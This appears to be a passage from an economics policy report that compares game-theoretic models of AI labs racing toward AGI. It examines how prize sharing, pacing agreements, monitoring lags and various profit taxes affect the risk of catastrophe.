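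In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the harm from a catastrophe does not affect the choice to deploy, and sharing the prize can stop the rush completely. Suppose deploying costs 10 and the AI has an even chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, each player wants to deploy first once a safe AI is worth more than 20. If the loser gets a quarter of that value, the threshold rises to 40. If the two share it equally, neither player ever gains by going first.

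The two models therefore agree that the prize drives the race but disagree about what happens without it. Gan's labs keep hurrying because the model penalizes waiting and each lab's own speed adds to the hazard. That seems closer to how a real company would behave, since it would want its profits sooner even without competitors.

Other policies could address the hazard that labs ignore. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* pairs prize sharing with a large deposit, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. In its two-player model, the deposit would have to equal twice the cost of the catastrophe to fully align private and public interests. According to the paper, nobody could post that much for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still help.

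Gan considers what would happen if every lab published its capability findings immediately. The labs would advance together, and none would gain a head start from its research. Any lab that sped up would also speed up the others and would face all of the resulting hazard. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it. In practice, publication would fall short of this because labs would delay releases or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could read the findings.

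### How much of the danger the prize explains

The risk is 75% in the race and about 6% under the common rule, a difference of 69 percentage points. It is natural to ask how much of that difference is due to the prize and how much to the hazard externality. Gan removes each cause separately:

| | Speed helps win the prize | Speed does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Each lab counts a third of its hazard** | Hurdle 8.3%, risk 75% | Hurdle 0.75%, risk 12% |
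| **Each lab counts all of its hazard** | Hurdle 2.75%, risk 33% | Hurdle 0.25%, risk 6% |

First removing the contest for the prize (the top row) lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the difference. If labs already count all the hazard they add (the bottom row), removing the contest lowers the risk by only 27 points, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab gains 0.25% from impatience and 2.5% from the prize by moving a month faster. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of both gains, so the prize adds 7.5 points to the hurdle in the top row and 2.5 in the bottom row. Neither 91% nor 39% is the true share, because there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them.

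For a government considering a tax, the top row applies if nothing else makes labs take into account the harm they do to each other. If strict liability or some other policy already did that, removing the prize would lower the risk from 33% to 6%. The tax would then lower the risk by fewer percentage points than in the top row, but it would still remove most of the remaining risk.

All these figures depend on the 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also sets the full-speed risk at 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's (2022) estimate of the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. The forecasters' individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The five who had not been highly engaged in the effective altruism movement before joining the group gave a combined estimate of 14%.

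At a 25% risk, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, and removing it second closes 20%. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality now explains more of the gap than the contest does. Because less is at stake in each month of delay, impatience and ignored harm explain more of why labs race. Taking away the whole prize would still lower the risk from 25% to about 10%.

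Gan calls 25% a cautious low estimate, because a forecast for the whole century includes futures in which the takeoff is slow or never happens. Samotsvety also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. That seems a better match for a model that assumes powerful AI, although the forecast is still not conditional on labs going at full speed. If the full-speed risk were below about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the 50% research share, so the prize would not be needed to explain it.

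The lower risk also means that Gan has to refit κ to keep labs at 50%, and the published figures imply a value of about 0.01. That is oddly low, since a full year's lead would then multiply a lab's odds by only 1.12. If a lead helps much more than that and the danger is this low, the model implies that labs would put well over half their compute into capability research.

### Large prizes and decisive races look the same

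Only the product κπ appears in the racing condition, so a large prize that depends weakly on speed has the same effect as a smaller prize that depends strongly on it. We cannot distinguish these cases by observing how fast labs race, so Gan has to assume that π is 0.5.

A tax on the prize affects the two cases differently. Suppose the prize is worth 22B, so that π is 0.88. To produce the same race, κ would have to be 0.043, and a year's lead would multiply a lab's odds by 1.7 instead of 2.5. A two-thirds tax would then lower π only to 0.71 and the risk to about 66%, compared with 49% in the main example. If the prize were worth a third of B, the same tax would bring the risk below 49%. As in Polborn's model, a tax has the least effect when the prize is very large compared with everything else a lab could lose.

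Evidence on how much a lead is worth would help distinguish the two. For example, if customers quickly switch to whichever model is currently best, arriving early may not bring much lasting profit, which would suggest a low κ. The prize would then have to be large to explain a fast race, and a tax on it would achieve less than the table suggests.

B is just as uncertain. It represents what a surviving lab is worth without the prize, but the lab's leaders may also value staying alive, and a profit tax does not reduce that value. Suppose staying alive is worth another B to each lab's leaders. The prize share before tax is then 3B/(3B + 6B), or 0.33. A flat 50% tax on all profits would lower it to 0.25, so the tax would no longer be neutral. With κ refitted to the same race, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 6.4%, and the risk to a little under 66%.

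### Fixed safety effort

A smaller prize makes teams take more precautions in the 2013 model, but in Gan's model it only makes labs slower, because every lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research whatever the prize. If labs could choose that share, they would move compute from customers to safety research without lowering their payoffs, because the payoffs leave out revenue from customers during the takeoff. The model therefore cannot be used to predict whether a tax would make labs put more or less into safety research.

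Gan's model can show how labs would respond if someone else raised their safety effort. When every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but under a common rule with the same safety share it would be only 4.1%. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes 25% more productive, so the risk falls to 66% instead of the 63% it would reach at their old speed.

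Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and does not limit speed. In the model, it may therefore reduce the risk, but each lab still has as much to gain from going faster. A tax on the prize would reduce that gain.

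Each lab in the model also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff, which could last from 15 months to almost six years. It cannot speed up after falling behind, or slow down because a rival has slowed down. It also cannot become more cautious near the end, even though three quarters of the hazard in a full-speed takeoff comes in the last three months.

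## When firms can slow down in response to each other

Gan's labs cannot slow down in response to their rivals, but leaders of real AI companies seem to want that option. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

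### Speed, safety and profit

In this model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is how advanced its AI is, measured as the sum of its past progress.

A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold, and the less capable firm adds nothing to the risk. If the more capable firm pauses after passing the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

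Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, each earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit (in Polborn's model it stood for decisiveness), and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2 and β is 1. If one firm advances by a unit alone, its profit grows 7.4-fold and its rival's falls by 63%. If both advance by a unit, both profits grow 2.7-fold.

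This model has no single prize or finish line. A firm is tempted to hurry because its profit grows with its capability. If every profit were ten times larger, firms would behave the same way, because the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down and the profits it would lose in a disaster would both be ten times larger.

### Racing, pacing and the range in between

Suppose the two firms are level at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ (lambda). If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β but they face the hazard. If both pace, moving at speed g along the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β) but they are safe. Each therefore gives up (1 − g)(α − β) in growth to avoid λ, and both do better by pacing if

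λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

When the hazard is below this cutoff, pacing cannot last. Each firm gets a higher payoff when both race than when both pace, and either firm can guarantee itself at least that higher payoff by starting to race, whatever its rival does.

When the hazard is above the cutoff, both firms would like to pace together, but neither can slow the other down just by slowing down itself. Take a leader at the threshold whose rival will race no matter what. By pacing until the rival draws level, the leader avoids the hazard for a while. But it gives up (1 − g)α in growth and gets nothing back from a slower rival. It therefore prefers to slow down only if

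λ > (1 − g)α.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0:

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh test each strategy in every position the firms could be in, including positions they would never reach by following it. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they move along it together.

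Their example has a hazard equivalent to 0.9, so either outcome is possible. The leader is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the discount rate is 3. Racing is worth 0.345 times the leader's current rate of profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 times that rate if the rival will keep racing after it draws level, but 0.370 under the model's formula if the rival will then join it in pacing. The danger is the same in both cases, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

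The label "only pacing" does not rule out every stretch of racing. Above the upper cutoff, always racing fails as a strategy because a firm that found itself ahead would want to slow down. If the firms are exactly level, one that slows down alone does not reduce the risk at first, as in Polborn's model, but it puts its rival in the lead. The rival then alone determines the risk and has its own reason to slow down, so a threat to keep racing regardless is hard to believe.

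### Why more danger can bring more restraint

In this model, a more dangerous technology can lead to a lower risk of disaster. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race, and the chance of disaster is 33% in the first unit of time and approaches certainty in the long run. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms may pace instead, in which case they face no risk if they start at the threshold. Greater danger makes racing less profitable for both firms, so each has less to gain by breaking away and more reason to expect the other to hold back.

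Danger does not have this effect if the firms are too far above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms will pause to let safety catch up only if they are no more than 0.062 above the threshold. Beyond that, they would lose too much growth and remain exposed to the hazard for too long while waiting, so they race forever even under the pacing strategy. An agreement to slow down could therefore come too late to be worth keeping.

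Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because a firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as the firms move further above the threshold, since patient firms care more about the greater danger later in the race. It does not change the cutoffs if the hazard is constant.

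Cooperation between the firms can endanger everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than α, there is an equilibrium in which both firms earn more than they would by pacing. In this equilibrium, each firm tolerates a period of risky development by the other in exchange for one of its own.

### Taxing the growth of profit

The model has no tax, so the tax calculations in this section are this report's own. A proportional tax again changes nothing.

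A progressive tax can make a difference if it slows the growth of after-tax profit. The easiest such tax to analyse lets a firm keep its profit raised to the power 1 − p, with profit measured in multiples of a base amount. If p is 0.25, a firm that earns 16 times the base amount keeps 8 times that amount and pays an average rate of 50%. A firm that earns 10,000 times the base amount keeps 1,000 times that amount and pays 90%. A firm that earns less than the base amount receives a subsidy.

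After this tax, a firm's profit is

exp[(1 − p)αA_i − (1 − p)βA_j].

This is the original formula with α and β both multiplied by 1 − p, so the tax multiplies both cutoffs by 1 − p as well. With p at 0.25, they fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.375 and 0.75. The tax has these effects at different levels of hazard:

| Hazard | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Only racing | Only racing |
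| 0.45 | Only racing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.60 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.90 | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, perpetual racing stops being an equilibrium. The leader with a lead of 0.1 shows why. These are the values of its options as multiples of its current after-tax profit:

| Leader's plan | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 0.345 | 0.317 |
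| Pace until the rival draws level, then both race | 0.340 | 0.325 |
| Pace until the rival draws level, then both pace | 0.370 | 0.359 |

With the tax, the leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, whereas without it the leader slows down only if it trusts its rival to join in. Any p above 0.1 is enough in this example. A tax cannot change as much in Polborn's model, where full recklessness always remains an equilibrium. The tax also gives the firms more room to recover from a late start, because level firms will now wait for safety if they are up to 0.091 above the threshold, instead of 0.062.

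At a hazard of 0.45, the benefit is less certain, because the tax makes pacing possible but the firms could still keep racing if each expects the other to.

The same tax also helps in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never start again. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms that can see each other's decisions stop no later than when the hazard reaches the proportional rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. The absolute size of the prize again has no effect. In one example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4, while a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level. If they continue to the latest stopping point, the chance of disaster is 78%. A tax with p at 0.25 would lower the 0.8 to 0.6, so the latest stopping point would come sooner and the chance of disaster would be 63%.

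### How far the tax result can be trusted

No country taxes profits on a schedule like this one. The average rate has to keep rising towards 100% as profits grow, whereas an ordinary tax with brackets has a top rate. Under a 50% tax on profit above 20, for example, a firm that earns 40 keeps 30, and a 10% rise in its profit raises what it keeps by 6.7%. A firm that earns 1,000 keeps 510, and the same percentage rise in its profit raises what it keeps by 9.8%. For a firm this large, the tax is almost proportional and has almost no effect on its choice of speed.

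Firms will pace permanently only if pacing is worthwhile at every level of capability they will reach, as Fudenberg and Koh show for a wider range of profit formulas. If the firms would not pace without a tax, a tax with a fixed threshold cannot keep them pacing forever, because their profits will eventually outgrow the threshold. The government would have to keep raising the top rate or the threshold as the industry grew.

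The exercise also assumes that the tax does not affect safety research, but a modest loss of that research could cancel the tax's whole benefit. If the tax reduced the safety threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, the upper cutoff would rise from 0.75 back to 0.9, and perpetual racing would again be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9.

The assumption of a constant hazard is less of a problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would make racing equally valuable. The tax lowers this equivalent hazard to about 0.855, because it makes firms give more weight to the early, safer part of the race. That is still above the new cutoff of 0.75.

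The example's speeds and growth rates are illustrative and do not describe the AI industry. If firms discount the future by 10% a year, the example's discount rate of 3 makes one unit of time 30 years long. Racing then raises each firm's profit by only about 3% a year. The model must assume that profits in a joint race grow more slowly than firms discount them, because otherwise the value of racing could be infinite. It therefore suits long, steady competition better than a sudden boom.

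### Progress that rivals cannot see

So far, each firm could see its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L, to allow for AI models that companies use internally before releasing them. A firm's new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to its rival only after this lag.

The firms can then sustain pacing by threatening to race. Each keeps to speed g as long as everything its rival deploys is consistent with pacing, and races if it ever sees a departure. But a firm that cheats has time L before its rival finds out, and builds a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps that lead because both firms race afterwards, so the gain from cheating grows with the lag.

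Between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag at which pacing survives in the example is 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would have a lead of 0.30, which would raise its profit 84% above what it would earn by pacing. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because each firm would rather pace whatever its rival does.

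The progressive tax makes a hidden lead less valuable. With p at only 0.05, the longest lag at which an agreement to pace holds rises from 0.61 to 0.85, and with p at 0.1 or above it holds at any lag. But both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and every level of hazard. This is a weaker test than the one used for the earlier results, because it doesn't require that a firm would keep racing after its rival slowed down. So when progress is hidden, the tax can protect an agreement to pace but can't guarantee that the firms reach one.

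Firms could also shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator track it, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In the 2013 model, knowing that a rival was close could make the leader cut its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this knowledge helps because a firm that can see what its rival does can respond to it.

Faster detection can still do harm if each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms that are willing to stop might agree on a date, but each would be tempted to carry on until it saw that the other had stopped, and if both did this, neither would stop. Fast detection makes the temptation stronger because a firm can check on its rival without racing alone for long.

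In one example, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is sensible. Stopping together works only if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If detection takes less than about 0.6 units, a sensible firm gains by stopping first, because a sensible rival will notice quickly and follow. Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, at least between firms that trust each other very little.

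### When a shared disaster has no effect on the decision

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about danger in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. His model is an option game, which treats a chance to make an irreversible investment as an option that a player can use now or keep for later. Uncertainty normally makes waiting more attractive, but a player that waits may lose the prize to a rival.

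Two players compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. The AI is safe with probability q, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AI is worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. An unsafe one costs each player C. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)C − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)C.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)C, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. As long as S is below a half, leading is better whenever

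V > I / [(1 − 2S)q].

With the numbers used earlier (a cost of 10, an even chance of safety and no prize for the follower), each player wants to go first if a safe AI is worth more than 20. Suppose a safe AI is worth 60 and a catastrophe would lower each player's payoff by 100. The leader then expects 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, while the follower expects −50. Each player would rather lead than follow, even though it would expect to do better if nobody deployed.

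Deployment is worthwhile only if a safe AI is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the *suicide region*. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the region would stretch from 20 to 1,020, because a larger loss makes deployment a worse choice but no less likely.

Danger can even lead players to deploy sooner if each thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a player believes its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 50% chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, going first reduces the player's expected loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The player would deploy an AI of any positive value, and would be even more eager to do so if the possible catastrophe were worse.

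The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. When Tan compares −30 with −50, he assumes that the rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI instead. If both players held back, each would get 0. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can change what its rival does next, and a leader that slows down also reduces the risk directly.

Tan assumes that each player takes its rival's acceleration for granted, and defends this on the grounds that the players are already racing. In a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, players instead decide before the race whether to cooperate, and cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down in the middle of a race. Whether a player can see its rival's restraint and respond before it is too late seems to matter more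 than whether the race has started.

This leads to different predictions about a warning shot, a limited disaster that shows how dangerous the technology is. Tan expects it to have little effect on the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if firms learned that the hazard was 0.9 rather than 0.4, pacing would become possible, and if they learned that it was above 1.0, perpetual racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

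Tan agrees that monitoring can help early on. A leader that knows its rival is far from being able to deploy can stop worrying about being beaten and consider the danger. Near the end, however, a player that sees it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never face a final loss like this, because a firm that is behind keeps earning and may catch up. Their model seems closer to an industry that releases a long series of AI models, while Tan's seems closer to a race in which one deployment decides the outcome.

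A profit tax achieves less in Tan's model than in the 2013 model. If the leader can deduct the whole cost of deployment, a flat tax reduces the gain and the cost by the same proportion, so each player still wants to go first once a safe AI is worth more than 20. A flat tax worked in the 2013 model if developers also feared losses that the tax did not reduce, but those losses do not make it work in Tan's model because leading and following carry the same risk of them. A progressive tax also fails to stop the rush if it leaves the winner with more than 20, however much it takes from a larger prize.

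## Taxes, research spending and entry into the race

In Tan's model, the effect of a tax depends partly on whether the leader can deduct the cost of deployment. Deductions matter more when firms can spend money to move faster, because a tax can then change how much they spend. The tax calculations in this section are original to this report.

### Taxes with and without deductions

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. The loser gets nothing, there is no risk of disaster, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending (Tullock's formula with k = 1). If A spends x and B spends y, A expects

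100 × x/(x + y) − x.

An extra unit of spending raises A's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². A keeps spending until that increase, multiplied by the prize, equals the unit's cost of 1. If both firms spend the same amount, the condition becomes 100/(4x) = 1, so each spends 25.

A 40% tax on the prize, with no deduction for research, leaves the winner with 60. The condition is then 60/(4x) = 1, and each firm spends 15. If firms can deduct all their research costs and losers get a refund, A expects

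0.6 × [100 × x/(x + y) − x].

This is 60% of what A expected before, whatever the firms spend. The spending that was best without the tax is still best, so each firm again spends 25.

| Tax on a prize of 100 | Each firm spends | Each firm expects after tax | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40%, no deduction | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 40%, only the winner can deduct | 21.4 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
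| 40%, full deduction and refunds | 25 | 15 | 20 |

With full deduction, the government is in effect a partner that pays 40% of the research bill and collects 40% of the prize. A firm that spends 25 and loses receives 10 from the government. Economists call a tax that lets firms deduct their spending immediately a cash-flow tax. *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry* reports the same neutrality for people deciding whether to start a business.

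Delaying the deduction makes it worth less. If a firm must spread it over five equal yearly instalments, starting immediately, and discounts the future at 10% a year, the deduction is worth 83% of its face value. If losing firms get refunds, each firm then spends 22.5.

Both firms have an even chance of winning in every row of the table, so the tax without a deduction slows the race without changing who is likely to win. Whether it also makes the race safer depends on what the firms cut, which this contest can't show because it models only speed.

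### A race that only the strongest team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar contest to argue for taxing AI. A journal published the paper in 2020. They call the race an all-pay contest because losers have to pay for their research too. A team's chance of building AGI first is

a × x / (b + x + y),

where x is its own spending, y is its rival's, a is the highest chance its technology allows, and b is the difficulty of the problem. When b is above 0, it is possible that nobody succeeds.

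Each team wants the best chance of winning, as long as it does not expect to lose money. If the prize is worth 100, each unit a team spends brings in 100a/(b + x + y) on average. The team keeps spending until the two teams' total spending, x + y, reaches 100a − b, where it breaks even. Naudé and Dimitri call this limit the team's competition coefficient.

If b is 10 for both teams, and a is 0.5 for team A and 0.4 for team B, their coefficients are 40 and 30. A spends 40, and B stays out because it cannot break even once total spending passes 30. A then has a 40% chance of building AGI. If several teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can divide the spending in any way, but the total is the same. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the race will never have many competitors, and in 2018 they counted about half a dozen serious ones.

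That conclusion depends on what the teams want. A spends 40 for a 40% chance of winning 100, so its expected profit is zero. If A cared about profit and B still cared only about winning, A would spend 8 and B would spend 22. The race would gain a competitor, yet the chance that anybody built AGI would fall from 40% to 32%. (One passage in the paper describes this effect the other way round, but its formal result is that the weaker team may enter when the stronger one maximises profit.)

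Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for an advanced AI that falls short of dominance. Suppose this prize is worth 50 and A's highest chance of getting it is also 0.5. A's coefficient rises to 65, and its chance of building AGI rises to 43%. A's technology limits that chance to 50%, so the 65% that a formula in the paper would give cannot be right. That figure is A's expected winnings from both prizes as a share of the main one.

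They suggest that governments offer intermediate prizes by buying AI systems from developers, with conditions such as limits on the AI's autonomy. These purchases would increase the total prize, which would encourage better research and might make competing too expensive for weaker teams. They acknowledge that a larger prize would also make AGI more likely and make public control of it more urgent.

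### From the contest to a tax on AI

Naudé and Dimitri's tax falls on the team that builds AGI, at a rate t that depends on how friendly the AGI is. A government scores friendliness, f, from 0 to 1 and sets t = 1 − f, so the owner of a perfectly friendly AGI pays nothing and the owner of the least friendly one loses the whole prize. The team cannot deduct its research. Its coefficient becomes 100(1 − t)a − b, which gives these results for team A:

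| Tax rate | A's spending | Chance of AGI | Spending if A could deduct all its costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 37% | 40 |
| 50% | 15 | 30% | 40 |
| 80% | 0 | 0% | 40 |

The deduction makes the tax neutral again, because a team that breaks even before a cash-flow tax also breaks even after it.

A tax without deductions can also change which team races. If B's problem were easier, with a b of 5, its coefficient without the tax would be 35 and it would still lose out to A. At a tax rate of 60%, A's coefficient would be 10 and B's would be 11, so B would enter instead.

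Teams in this model choose only how much to spend, not how safe to be. They cannot raise friendliness, although it affects the tax rate. Naudé and Dimitri take the link to safety from outside the model, using Armstrong and colleagues' idea that teams cut more corners when they have more competitors. They show that lower payoffs discourage teams from competing and infer that a tax would reduce the danger.

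The inference is weak because usually only one team enters even without a tax. In that case the tax has no competition to remove and only makes AGI less likely. Naudé and Dimitri also argue that greater spending improves the quality of research, which implies that a tax that reduces spending should lower that quality. Yet they write in their summary that taxation and public procurement together would "raise the amount of R&D needed to compete".

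The case that Naudé and Dimitri's tax improves safety would be stronger if teams could choose f, the friendliness of their AGI. A winner keeps a share f of the prize, so raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase what it keeps by 60%. Under the formula for the coefficient, this would be worthwhile if the friendlier design raised the cost of research by less than 60%. Unlike an ordinary profit tax, this one takes a larger share when the AGI is more dangerous. But the government would have to measure friendliness before the AGI did any damage, and then collect the tax from the owner of a technology they describe as potentially world-dominating.

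### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let each firm choose how to divide a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as adding market structure to the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

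When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from AGI until their number passes a critical level. Beyond that they expect to lose, but they race anyway because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI come sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level.

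UChicago Harris reports that the model assumes firms see enormous value in being first. A small model can show how the size of that prize might interact with budgets and the number of firms. The small model's equations and numbers were devised for this report to reproduce the pattern that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe.

Suppose a safe win is worth W = 100, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. C = 100 represents harms that a tax does not reduce, such as death. Each of N firms puts a share z of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. If a firm wins, z is also the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. A firm that spent its whole budget on speed would reach AGI at a rate of 0.4 a year, and firms discount the future at 10% a year.

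Write U for what the race is worth to a firm while it is still going on. Moving a little more money into speed makes the firm more likely to win soon, which would bring it W(1 − z) − Cz on average but would end the race and so cost it U. It also makes the firm's AGI more dangerous, at a cost of z(W + C). The firm is content with its choice when

W(1 − z) − Cz − z(W + C) = U,

which simplifies to

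W − 2z(W + C) = U.

When AGI arrives, each firm has a one in N chance of winning, but a catastrophe harms all of them. Each firm's expected payoff at that point is therefore W(1 − z)/N − Cz, and U is that payoff discounted for the time until AGI arrives.

At the critical number the arrival is worth nothing, so U is zero. The equations then give a z of 25% and an N of 3. For other numbers of firms, the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives is:

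| Firms | Original case | Half the budget each | Half the prize | Half of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 20.7% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 23.2% | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| 6 | 28.7% | 28.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |

Halving the budget raises the risk with two firms and lowers it with six. With two firms, each expects to benefit from AGI. A smaller budget delays that benefit, which makes it worth less today, so the firms take less care to protect it. With six firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, mostly because of what its rivals might build. A smaller budget delays that loss, so each firm has slightly less reason to rush to win first.

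Halving the prize lowers the risk in every row, and by much more than halving the budget changes it. The prize affects the risk through enmity, the ratio W/(W + C). At the critical number, the risk is half of enmity. Halving the prize also lowers the critical number from 3 to 2.5, so a budget cut then lowers the risk with three firms.

With six firms, halving the prize raises each firm's expected payoff from −14.6 to −11.5, even if the government wastes the tax revenue, because the race becomes safer. This fits a remark by Bueno de Mesquita, reported by UChicago Harris, that companies can have selfish reasons to support regulation of their whole industry. A firm may want rules because they reduce the pressure to keep up with its rivals.

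The relative sizes of these effects depend on the invented numbers. For instance, if a catastrophe cost the firms only money, a tax could reduce both W and C, and would then improve safety less.

### Taxes that take money during the race

A tax on the eventual prize takes no cash from a lab until somebody wins, although it may reduce how much investors put in beforehand. A tax on current profits takes money immediately, but only from profitable firms. Google and Meta, for example, could pay it out of advertising profits that might otherwise fund AI research. A tax on revenue or computing power would also reach unprofitable labs.

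If there are only a few competitors, reducing their funds could make them less careful. Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting the rest so that they can pay for both safety and new capabilities. In the small model, two firms with the original budget are safer than two with half of it, but two with half the budget are still safer than six with the full budget.

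A cash-flow tax with immediate refunds adds to a lab's cash while it is making losses. At a rate of 40%, a lab with 100 of its own money can pay for 167 of research, because the government refunds the other 67. The tax was neutral in the first contest, where firms could spend as much as they liked. For labs that are short of money, it works like a grant. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a grant would bring AGI sooner, and would make it safer if there were few firms but more dangerous if there were many.

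A government could also let firms deduct safety research but not capability research. At a 40% tax rate, with refunds for losses, a dollar of safety research would cost a firm 60 cents, while a dollar of capability research would cost the full dollar. This resembles the tax credits that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favour. The deduction would give firms a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, and much research is hard to classify as one or the other.

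Impatience can have the same effect as a smaller budget. Only the ratio of the budget to the discount rate matters for risk in the small model, so raising the discount rate from 10% to 20% gives the figures in the half-budget column. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it. If that applied to AI executives, a race with few firms would become more dangerous as the danger became better known.

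Smaller budgets slow the race even where they don't change how careful firms are. With three firms, halving every budget doubles the average wait for AGI from 3.3 years to 6.7, but the chance of catastrophe when it arrives stays at 25%. The chance of a catastrophe within five years falls from 19% to 13% only because AGI tends to arrive later. The eventual risk would fall only if somebody used the extra time to reduce it, for example by doing safety research outside the competing firms.

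### When a tax keeps firms out

A tax can also reduce the number of competitors, if joining the race has a cost. In the first contest, N firms would each spend 100(N − 1)/N² on research and expect a profit of 100/N². If it costs 5 to enter, four firms join, because a fifth would expect only 4. The effects of a 40% tax depend on which costs firms can deduct:

| Tax on a prize of 100 | Firms that enter | Total research spending |
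|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 75 |
| 40%, no deductions | 3 | 40 |
| 40%, research deductible | 3 | 67 |
| 40%, research and entry costs deductible | 4 | 75 |

The third row could describe a start-up whose founders work for years without pay. They can't deduct the income they gave up, so even a tax that refunds every recorded expense may discourage them from starting.

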